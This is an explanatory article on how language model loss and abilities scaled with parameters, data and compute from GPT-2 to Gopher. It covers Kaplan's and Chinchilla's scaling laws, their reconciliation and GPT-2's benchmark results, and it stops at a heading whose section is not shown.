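# Scaling Trends in Language Models, 2019 to 2021, and Early Forecasts of Their Usefulness

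## Language models from GPT-2 to 2021, and what was in dispute

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It predicts what comes next, one small unit at a time, and can write by picking a likely next unit, adding it to the text and predicting again. Claude Shannon fitted simple models to tables of English word statistics in 1948, and engineers later used their descendants for speech recognition, spelling correction and translation. Between February 2019 and December 2021, the largest models grew several-hundredfold. As they grew, they became better at answering questions, translating and summarising without being trained for those tasks, and their errors fell along fairly regular curves. People who wanted to forecast powerful AI could extrapolate these curves, but they disagreed about what the curves measured.

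### How a model learns to predict text

The unit that a model reads and predicts is the token, a word or part of a word. GPT-2, which the San Francisco company OpenAI announced in February 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model puts a probability on every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a formula that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, took as their starting point:

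$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the text so far into a prediction of the next token, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. They start out random. During training, a computer runs the model over real text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it, so developers could train on whatever they could collect from the web.

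The loss measures a model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and the next token is "cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave "cup" a probability of only 0.05, the loss is 3.00 nats. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

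Researchers average this over a large body of text, and lower is better. They often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the smallest, with 117 million parameters, had a perplexity of 37.5, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, had 17.5. These correspond to average losses of 3.62 and 2.86 nats per word, so the typical probability given to the right word rose from about 2.7% to about 5.7%.

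Average loss weights every token equally, but readers care about some errors more than others. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports on an October 2020 workshop about GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, where a participant said that people mind a wrong age far more than a misplaced preposition. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which describes Gopher, a model from the London laboratory DeepMind, acknowledges that next-token training only approximates any particular goal, since the model has to predict everything in the sequence and not just the parts that matter to someone. A fall in loss therefore shows that a model predicts text better, but not whether it makes fewer of the errors that readers mind most.

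Training compute is the total arithmetic that a training run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For these models a rough rule suffices. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

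$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP.}$$

That agrees with the estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Another common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

As methods improve, the same amount of compute also produces better results, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. OpenAI found that the Transformer, the neural-network design that GPT-2 and its successors share, outperformed the leading design of three years earlier at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute.

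### One model per task, or one model for many

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it. They took a model that had already learned from general text and trained it further on labelled examples of the task, which changed its parameters. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and a new set for every task. Fine-tuned models scored well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. But many tasks that people might want a language system to do, such as critiquing a short story, have no such set of examples, and nobody is likely to compile one. Brown and colleagues also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns in it, so that a "human-level"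 score exaggerates how well the model does the underlying task.

The alternative is prompting, in which the user writes the task into the text that the model is to continue, and the model's parameters stay unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. For instance, a user might give several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence for the model to translate.

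Radford and colleagues suggested that a model can learn tasks by predicting text because ordinary writing contains many examples of tasks already done. Their training set was the text of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and in it they found English sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it. A model that predicts such passages well has to learn some translation. They called the systems of the day "narrow experts" and wanted to build generalists.

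General-purpose language models still performed poorly in 2019. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. A year later, Brown and colleagues noted that this score was more than 35 points behind the best and that GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries. They wrote that the approach needed substantial improvement before it could be practical.

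Much of the later argument about usefulness depends on whether each application needs its own labelled data or only a prompt. When labelled data is needed, a better language model is a better component, but somebody still has to do the work for each task. With prompting, one training run can serve uses its developers never thought of.

### The models

The table lists the main models of the period. The token counts for GPT-3 and Gopher come from Rae and colleagues. The count for Megatron-Turing NLG is the total for the datasets listed by Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*.

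| Model | Announced | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | – (40 GB of text) |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | – |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | about 270 billion |
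| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion |

T5 differs from the other models in the table because Google trained it to fill in stretches deleted from a text and fine-tuned it for its tasks. The table leaves out "mixture-of-experts" models, some with over a trillion parameters, because they use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so their sizes are not comparable with those of the other models.

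The parameter count rose about 350-fold in the 32 months from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG. The amount of training text grew more slowly, and it was nearly the same for the three largest models whose text counts are in the table. Developers were using their extra compute to train larger models, and the next section discusses whether that was a good use of it.

The size of models had become an engineering problem in itself. Smith and colleagues estimated that training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so their model needed over 10 terabytes before it processed any text, and a single copy was spread across 280 NVIDIA processors. At the speeds they measured, 3,360 of these processors would need about a month for the full training run (arithmetic from their figures). Few organisations could do this, and every developer in the table is a company.

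### How fast training compute grew

The best-known estimate of growth in training compute predates GPT-2. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as computer chips did, would have given a sevenfold increase. The chart behind the estimate, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise multiplied the number of processors by the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually one third. For the 2012 classifier, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

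The extrapolation was the weak point. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, but a budget can grow tenfold a year only while it is small. Two months after the post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI said that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

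Growth in training compute soon slowed. Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times the compute of the 2017 Go program, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant a factor of about 500. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, against OpenAI's original 15, and concluded that both earlier studies had treated two trends as one. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while compute for a separate group of very large systems, starting in late 2015, had doubled about every ten months. The ten-month figure rests on 16 systems, which the team chose by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they said the apparent slowdown might be noise.

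A ten-month doubling was probably too slow for language models. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest language models grew far faster than the rest of the field's until about mid-2020, as they caught up, and then grew about fivefold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can be used to test both the ten-month doubling and OpenAI's faster 2018 rate. Extrapolated from GPT-3, the 2018 rate would have put the largest model of that month near 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the ten-month doubling near 3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, so the first figure is about fifteen times too high and the second about six times too low.

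In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, most of the growth still comes from higher spending, and a smaller part comes from better hardware.

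### What was in dispute in 2020

Many of the optimists shared a reading of AI's history that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had stated bluntly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use more computation overtook those systems. He named two such methods, search and learning.

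Sutton's essay is a page or two of well-chosen cases and does not mention language models as such. It supports the case for them only partly. Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, whereas the growth that OpenAI measured came mostly from spending more. He also asked for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and it is debatable which of these describes a model trained on human writing. The optimists took from him the scaling hypothesis, that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and compute, is enough to produce general ability.

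The dispute over it in 2020 ran together three questions that are better kept apart.

Researchers disagreed about whether the gains would continue. Brown and colleagues expected prompting to improve with model size as smoothly as the loss had. At the October 2020 workshop, which OpenAI and Stanford researchers attended with others under a rule of anonymity, one participant said that the growth in capabilities "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Most of the doubts on record were about the supply of compute. Carey raised this concern, as did Thompson and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that deep learning's need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving. Both arguments are compatible with the scaling trend holding, since they require only that nobody can afford the compute to extend it.

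One dispute was whether language models would be general. OpenAI's researchers had bet that they would be, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argued the case at length in 2020. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender were prominent critics of this view. Tamkin and colleagues report that some participants at the workshop thought language models would inevitably exploit accidental correlations and so never learn causes. One participant answered that enough text would contain natural experiments, from which a model could learn causes much as economists do.

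Researchers disagreed about whether these trends would make language models useful. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted writing assistants, better dialogue agents and better translation. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects. Some participants at the workshop thought the debate about understanding was beside the point, citing a man who won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French. Others replied that being mostly right is not enough if a system fails on rare but important inputs.

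Google and Microsoft had already put BERT, a Google model from 2018, into their search engines, and Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) took this as a sign that language systems had begun to have a meaningful economic effect. But BERT had 345 million parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-2's, and developers used it by fine-tuning. Its success showed that language models could be commercially useful as components. It was still unclear whether a model hundreds of times larger would be worth its cost to someone who only typed in a prompt.

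## Training experiments: how prediction error fell with scale

Researchers trained many language models that differed only in size, amount of training data or training compute. They measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on text it had not seen and fitted a curve to the results. If the curve kept its shape at larger scales, developers could use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. They could then estimate how much better the model would predict text, though not how much better it would be overall.

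The curve was nearly always a power law, which has the form

$$L(x) = \left(\frac{x_c}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *x* is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the compute, and *x*<sub>c</sub> and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2<sup>−α</sup>, so the points lie on a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and α is the steepness of that line. The exponents for language are below 0.1, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than 7%, whereas an exponent of 1 would halve it.

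### Experiments before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu varied the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and for each portion searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, error fell as a power law as the data grew, but the steepness varied widely. Ten times as much data reduced the loss of the image classifiers by about 55%, but that of the word-level language models by only 14%.

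On a log-log plot of prediction error against training data, changing a language model's design moved the line up or down but did not change its slope. Three rather different networks had the same exponent, 0.066, to within about 1%. The team knew of nothing that would make the line steeper. If nothing does, a better architecture gives a one-time gain, and further progress has to come from more data.

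When the prediction error of the largest language models drifted above the straight trend line, the team took this as a sign of poor training settings. They closed much of the gap by adjusting the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and the learning rate (how large each update is). This was sensible engineering, but it made the line partly a standard that the runs had to meet, so a real bend in the curve could be mistaken for a need for more tuning.

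Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together, on six image datasets and three of text. Apart from a correction for models so small that they only guess, their formula for the error was

$$\epsilon(m, n) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c_\infty$$

where *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters and *c*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of either removes. They then tested it as a forecaster would. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they fitted the formula to runs with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the data, and it gave the errors of the larger runs to within 4.5% on average. In a similar test on Wikipedia text the average error was 0.5%. The full text model had only 41 million parameters, though, so this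 was evidence about extrapolating from very small models to small ones.

### Kaplan's three laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the design to much larger Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper released in January, four months before GPT-3. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, all from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. This choice, which later turned out to matter, was made because the trend was cleaner without them.

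When only one factor held a model back, its loss followed one of three formulas:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*N* is the number of non-embedding parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, spent as efficiently as possible. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95, so a loss of 2.50 nats would fall to 2.37. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.050</sup>, or 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

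The table applies the compute formula to a range of budgets. The last column converts the loss *L* into the probability the model typically gives the right token, *e*<sup>−L</sup>.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

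Kaplan and colleagues described their power laws as diminishing returns. The steps in the middle column do shrink, but those in the last column grow slightly. Since both columns contain the same information, we can't tell from the formula alone whether a tenfold increase in compute helps less than the one before.

A Transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. At a fixed number of parameters, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Forecasters could therefore estimate a Transformer's loss largely from its parameter count. Older recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where a model has to use more of the preceding text.

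Kaplan and colleagues also measured their models' loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web, none of which they had used for training. As loss on the training distribution fell, loss on these texts fell in parallel, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. The improvement was therefore not limited to the collection of web pages used for training. All of these test sets were ordinary written text, so the result does not cover material unlike anything in the training data.

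The most influential result of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The model size that reached the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, *C*, grew as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text, and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data". Over the next two years, models grew while their training text did not, which roughly fit this advice.

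Kaplan and colleagues listed their doubts in an appendix. They had no theory to explain the scaling laws, and they wrote that without one it was hard to say when to trust the laws. The fits were poor for the smallest datasets. They also had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early, which might have improved those runs.

### Two laws that could not both hold

The same paper reported a contradiction between its formulas. Under the rule for allocating compute, the amount of training text grows only as about *C*<sup>0.26</sup>. The data formula gives the lowest loss a model can reach with a given amount of text, and at that rate of growth this limit falls as roughly *C*<sup>−0.03</sup>. The compute formula has the loss falling faster, as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, so the predicted loss must eventually drop below the limit.

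Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop/s-days, at 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>12</sup> tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move these numbers by a factor of ten either way. The rounded constants printed in the paper give a crossing nearer 10<sup>5</sup> petaflop/s-days. They concluded that at least one of the laws had to fail at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, so 1.7 nats was roughly the entropy of language, the unpredictability that no model can remove.

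The paper described the crossing as "many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a third of the compute estimated for the crossing, and had about a sixth of the parameters. Training the paper's largest model under its standard settings took about 14 petaflop/s-days, so GPT-3 tested the trend at about 260 times the compute. The trend held, with an exponent of 0.048 for the GPT-3 family of models against Kaplan's 0.050. At GPT-3's compute, the two formulas give losses of 1.73 and 1.76 nats, respectively. The two teams used different text, so the similarity of the exponents is more meaningful than the similarity of the losses.

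This result was the best evidence of the period that the curves could be extrapolated. It also counted against the bolder conjecture, since the loss came close to 1.7 nats without visibly levelling off. Later in 2020, OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate the lowest achievable loss on language data but could not get a meaningful figure.

### Images, video, mathematics and code

Kaplan and colleagues had said that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language. In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained the same kind of network to predict other things token by token: the pixels of web images, compressed video frames, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They fitted a power law plus a constant:

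$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They interpret the constant as the entropy of the data and the second term as the error that a better model could still remove. The table gives some of their fits against compute; the language figures come from earlier OpenAI work.

| Data | Floor *L*<sub>∞</sub> (nats per token) | Exponent of the removable loss | Best model size grows as |
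|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none found | 0.048 | *C*<sup>0.73</sup> |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | *C*<sup>0.64</sup> |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | *C*<sup>0.65</sup> |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | *C*<sup>0.71</sup> |
| Mathematics (harder problems than in training) | 0.14 | 0.17 | *C*<sup>0.69</sup> |

The exponent for language, much the smallest, can't be compared fairly with the others because its fit leaves out the floor. This omission makes a curve look shallower if it is in fact approaching a floor. For the smallest images, models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the floor, which is close to perfect prediction. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) found that the loss and the rate of wrong tokens followed similar power laws for a different way of generating images.

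The pattern was therefore not limited to English. One of the mathematics results, however, gives less reason to hope that scale produces reasoning. Henighan and colleagues tested their models on problems harder than any in the training data. Larger models did better on these problems, but they had no advantage over smaller models that scored equally well on ordinary problems.

Another OpenAI team asked how much a model's general training is worth when it moves to new material. The answer bears on the cost of applying a model to tasks with little data of their own. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others on ordinary text first and on Python afterwards. They then calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from nothing, to match the loss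 of one that had begun with text. When Python was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^{4}\; D_F^{\,0.18}\; N^{\,0.38}$$

where *D*<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, they measured a benefit worth about 1,000 times the Python it had seen. The fitted formula gives a little under 500 for the same case. A fit that looks excellent on logarithmic axes can still be wrong by a factor of two at a given point.

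In this formula, making a model ten times larger has about the same effect as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. When Python data was scarce, models trained on Python alone stopped improving with size, while those first trained on text kept improving. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated to a model of GPT-3's size with almost no Python data, and estimated that training on general text would help as much as 370 million characters of code. They speculated that this might be why large models can learn from a few examples in a prompt.

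"Scaling Laws for Transfer" tested transfer only to Python, with settings tuned for English. It measured loss on Python text, not whether the programs ran. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models pretrained on text ended up worse than if they had been trained from scratch on Python, an effect the team called ossification.

### Chinchilla and the balance of parameters and data

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been dividing their compute poorly between model size and training text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large needs twice as much text. With a thousand times the compute, both should grow about 32 times,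 whereas Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times the text.

As *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, describes it, the team estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, trained models of varying sizes on fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula for the final loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

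This is the form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019, with *E* as the floor. The best balance follows from a short calculation. Compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy more parameters only by giving up tokens. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction changes the two fractions by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \quad \text{so that} \quad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

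If the two exponents are about equal, *N* and *D* both grow as the square root of compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already set up this minimisation to illustrate a use of their formula, but had not run it on large language models.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and about four times the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. This direct comparison is stronger evidence than any of the fits because it does not depend on a curve-fitting method.

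In practice, the rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 and Gopher used only 1 to 2. For GPT-3's compute, the 20-token rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on a trillion tokens. Kaplan's constants give more than 300 billion parameters. The two results differ by a factor of six for the same compute budget, although both rules came from large and careful experiments.

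Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts, whereas Hoffmann's team included them. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be nearly all of a small one's. One of Kaplan's small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, embeddings add less than 6%. Leaving them out therefore makes small models count as much smaller, so size grows 3,750-fold between these two models by Kaplan's count and only about 220-fold by Hoffmann's.

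A rough calculation shows why this produces an exponent near Kaplan's. In a very small model, the total size is mostly embeddings and grows only as the cube root of the non-embedding count *N*. If Hoffmann's rule is right, the best number of tokens *D* grows in proportion to total size, and so as *N*<sup>1/3</sup>. Compute by Kaplan's count is 6*ND*, which then grows as *N*<sup>4/3</sup>, so the best *N* grows as *C*<sup>0.75</sup>. In a very large model, embeddings are a negligible share of the total, and the exponent falls to 0.5. In a fuller calculation, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula for 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan's team had used. They counted parameters and compute as Kaplan had and recovered an exponent close to 0.73.

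According to this explanation, Kaplan's measurements were sound, but the extrapolation from them was wrong because the true relation curved gently. It looked like a straight line over the range that the team could afford to study.

The way parameters were counted may not fully explain the result. Henighan and colleagues found exponents of 0.64 to 0.75 for images too, and their pixel models had only 256 possible values per token instead of 50,257, so embeddings made up a far smaller share of the parameters. Either image models really do gain more from added size than from added data, or something else in OpenAI's set-up raised the exponents. One candidate is the learning rates that Kaplan's team acknowledged not testing for short runs.

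Kaplan estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Such a small difference makes the best size hard to find by experiment, which also helps explain how so many developers missed the right balance.

After the correction, loss still fell smoothly with scale, and small runs could still be used to predict larger ones. The correction also removes most of the paper's contradiction. If training text grows as *C*<sup>0.5</sup>, the limit in Kaplan's data formula falls as *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>, almost exactly as fast as the loss in the compute formula. This calculation combines fits from two papers, so it shows only that the contradiction came mainly from the slow growth of data.

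Forecasters who relied on Kaplan's compute curve or on parameter counts could have been misled. The curve described only one training recipe, and a better recipe could reach a lower loss with the same compute. Parameter count became a poor summary of a model, since a 70-billion-parameter model could beat one with 530 billion. The 20-token rule is also only a guide to keeping training costs low. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

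### How far to trust the fits

A formula can fit its data almost perfectly and still extrapolate badly. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a hybrid of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas, tested Hoffmann's formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. On another, with nearly as close a fit, the ratio was about six. When the researchers fitted the formula to an L-shaped selection of the runs instead of all of them, its error far outside the fitted range was four times larger still.

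The new formula helped less than its fit suggested, and the choice of which runs to train mattered as much as the choice of formula. On the full set of runs in the first collection, the new formula nearly halved the error inside the fitted range, but at long range it was barely better than Hoffmann's (2.3 against 2.5 on the scale used there). It had a large advantage only with the L-shaped selection, where it cut the long-range error to about a sixth.

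The fitted values also depend on the training data and the model's architecture. *Chinchilla Scaling* mentions later work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, found power laws much like the Transformer's in three newer architectures, with up to 7 billion parameters. The shape of the network did affect performance in these models, however. The power-law form itself seems to be robust. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law can summarise what happens without explaining why. Without knowing the cause, researchers cannot tell in advance which changes to the model or its training will alter the fitted values.

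Forecasters in 2020 had less uncertainty about the loss a model would reach than about how best to reach it. Extending the compute curve by two or three orders of magnitude gave a fair estimate of GPT-3's loss. But the same experiments led to wrong conclusions about what sort of model to build, and therefore about how much data it would need and how expensive it would be to run.

### What a loss value leaves open

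These experiments did not show how low the loss must be before a model can draft a usable contract or answer a medical question safely. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it was important to find out whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to relevant language tasks. They suggested that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability, just as one cannot tell from steady economic growth which technologies produced it.

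A model can learn a rare skill with almost no change in its average loss. If one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, the model goes from useless to reliable at that skill. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 nats to 0.01, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0046 nats. Kaplan's team found that repeating a training run from a different random start changed the loss by about 0.02 nats, so the improvement could be too small to see on the loss curve.

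Small reductions in loss can still be quite valuable when the curve has almost flattened. Henighan and colleagues trained image models to predict pixels, then fine-tuned them to name the object in a picture. Larger models kept getting better at this, following a separate power law, even at sizes where the pixel loss had nearly reached its floor. They concluded that the last few bits of a prediction may hold much of its meaning. This was encouraging for anyone who wanted to keep scaling, though someone watching only the loss would have expected progress to stop.

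Experiments by Shen and colleagues show that models with similar losses can differ in their abilities. With the same compute, their three newer designs reached a slightly lower loss than a standard Transformer and did better on tests of common sense. The team then hid a question and its answer in a long document and asked each model to find them. The Transformer succeeded about half the time, and the best of the newer designs about 30% of the time.

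## Benchmark tests: how task performance changed with model size

Developers ran models of several sizes through benchmarks to see how larger models' better predictions affected their performance on tasks. Average scores across many tests rose steadily with model size. Results on individual tests were much less regular, with some scores rising steadily, others staying at the level of guessing for all but the largest model, and a few falling.

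### GPT-2 and testing without training

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 by prompting alone. For reading comprehension, the prompt was a passage, the conversation about it so far, and "A:". For summarisation, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and kept GPT-2's first three sentences. For translation, they listed English sentences with their French versions, joined by equals signs, and left the last pair unfinished. They called all their tests zero-shot, although the translation and trivia prompts contained worked examples and would have counted as few-shot a year later.

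GPT-2 did best on tasks similar to its training. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can predict only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. In the Children's Book Test, it picks a missing word from ten options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; the earlier records and human scores come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | 117 million parameters | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion | Earlier record | People |
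|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 46.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 59.2 | over 95 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 92 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 87.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 85.7 | 96 |

GPT-2 did poorly on tasks with more practical value. Its translations from English into French scored 5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. This was slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without translated sentence pairs. Even these results surprised the team, because they had filtered out non-English pages and found only 10 megabytes of French in the training text. GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on the usual overlap measure, against 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. The summaries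 also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

GPT-2 answered 4% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could search documents. The questions are hard to answer from memory. Radford tried 100 of them himself and got 14 right. The largest GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest, which suggested that such systems had been limited by their size. But the GPT-2 paper described the model's zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. Most scores in 2019 were too low to be useful, so the case for language models as general tools rested on how fast scores rose with model size.

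### Eight models and an average

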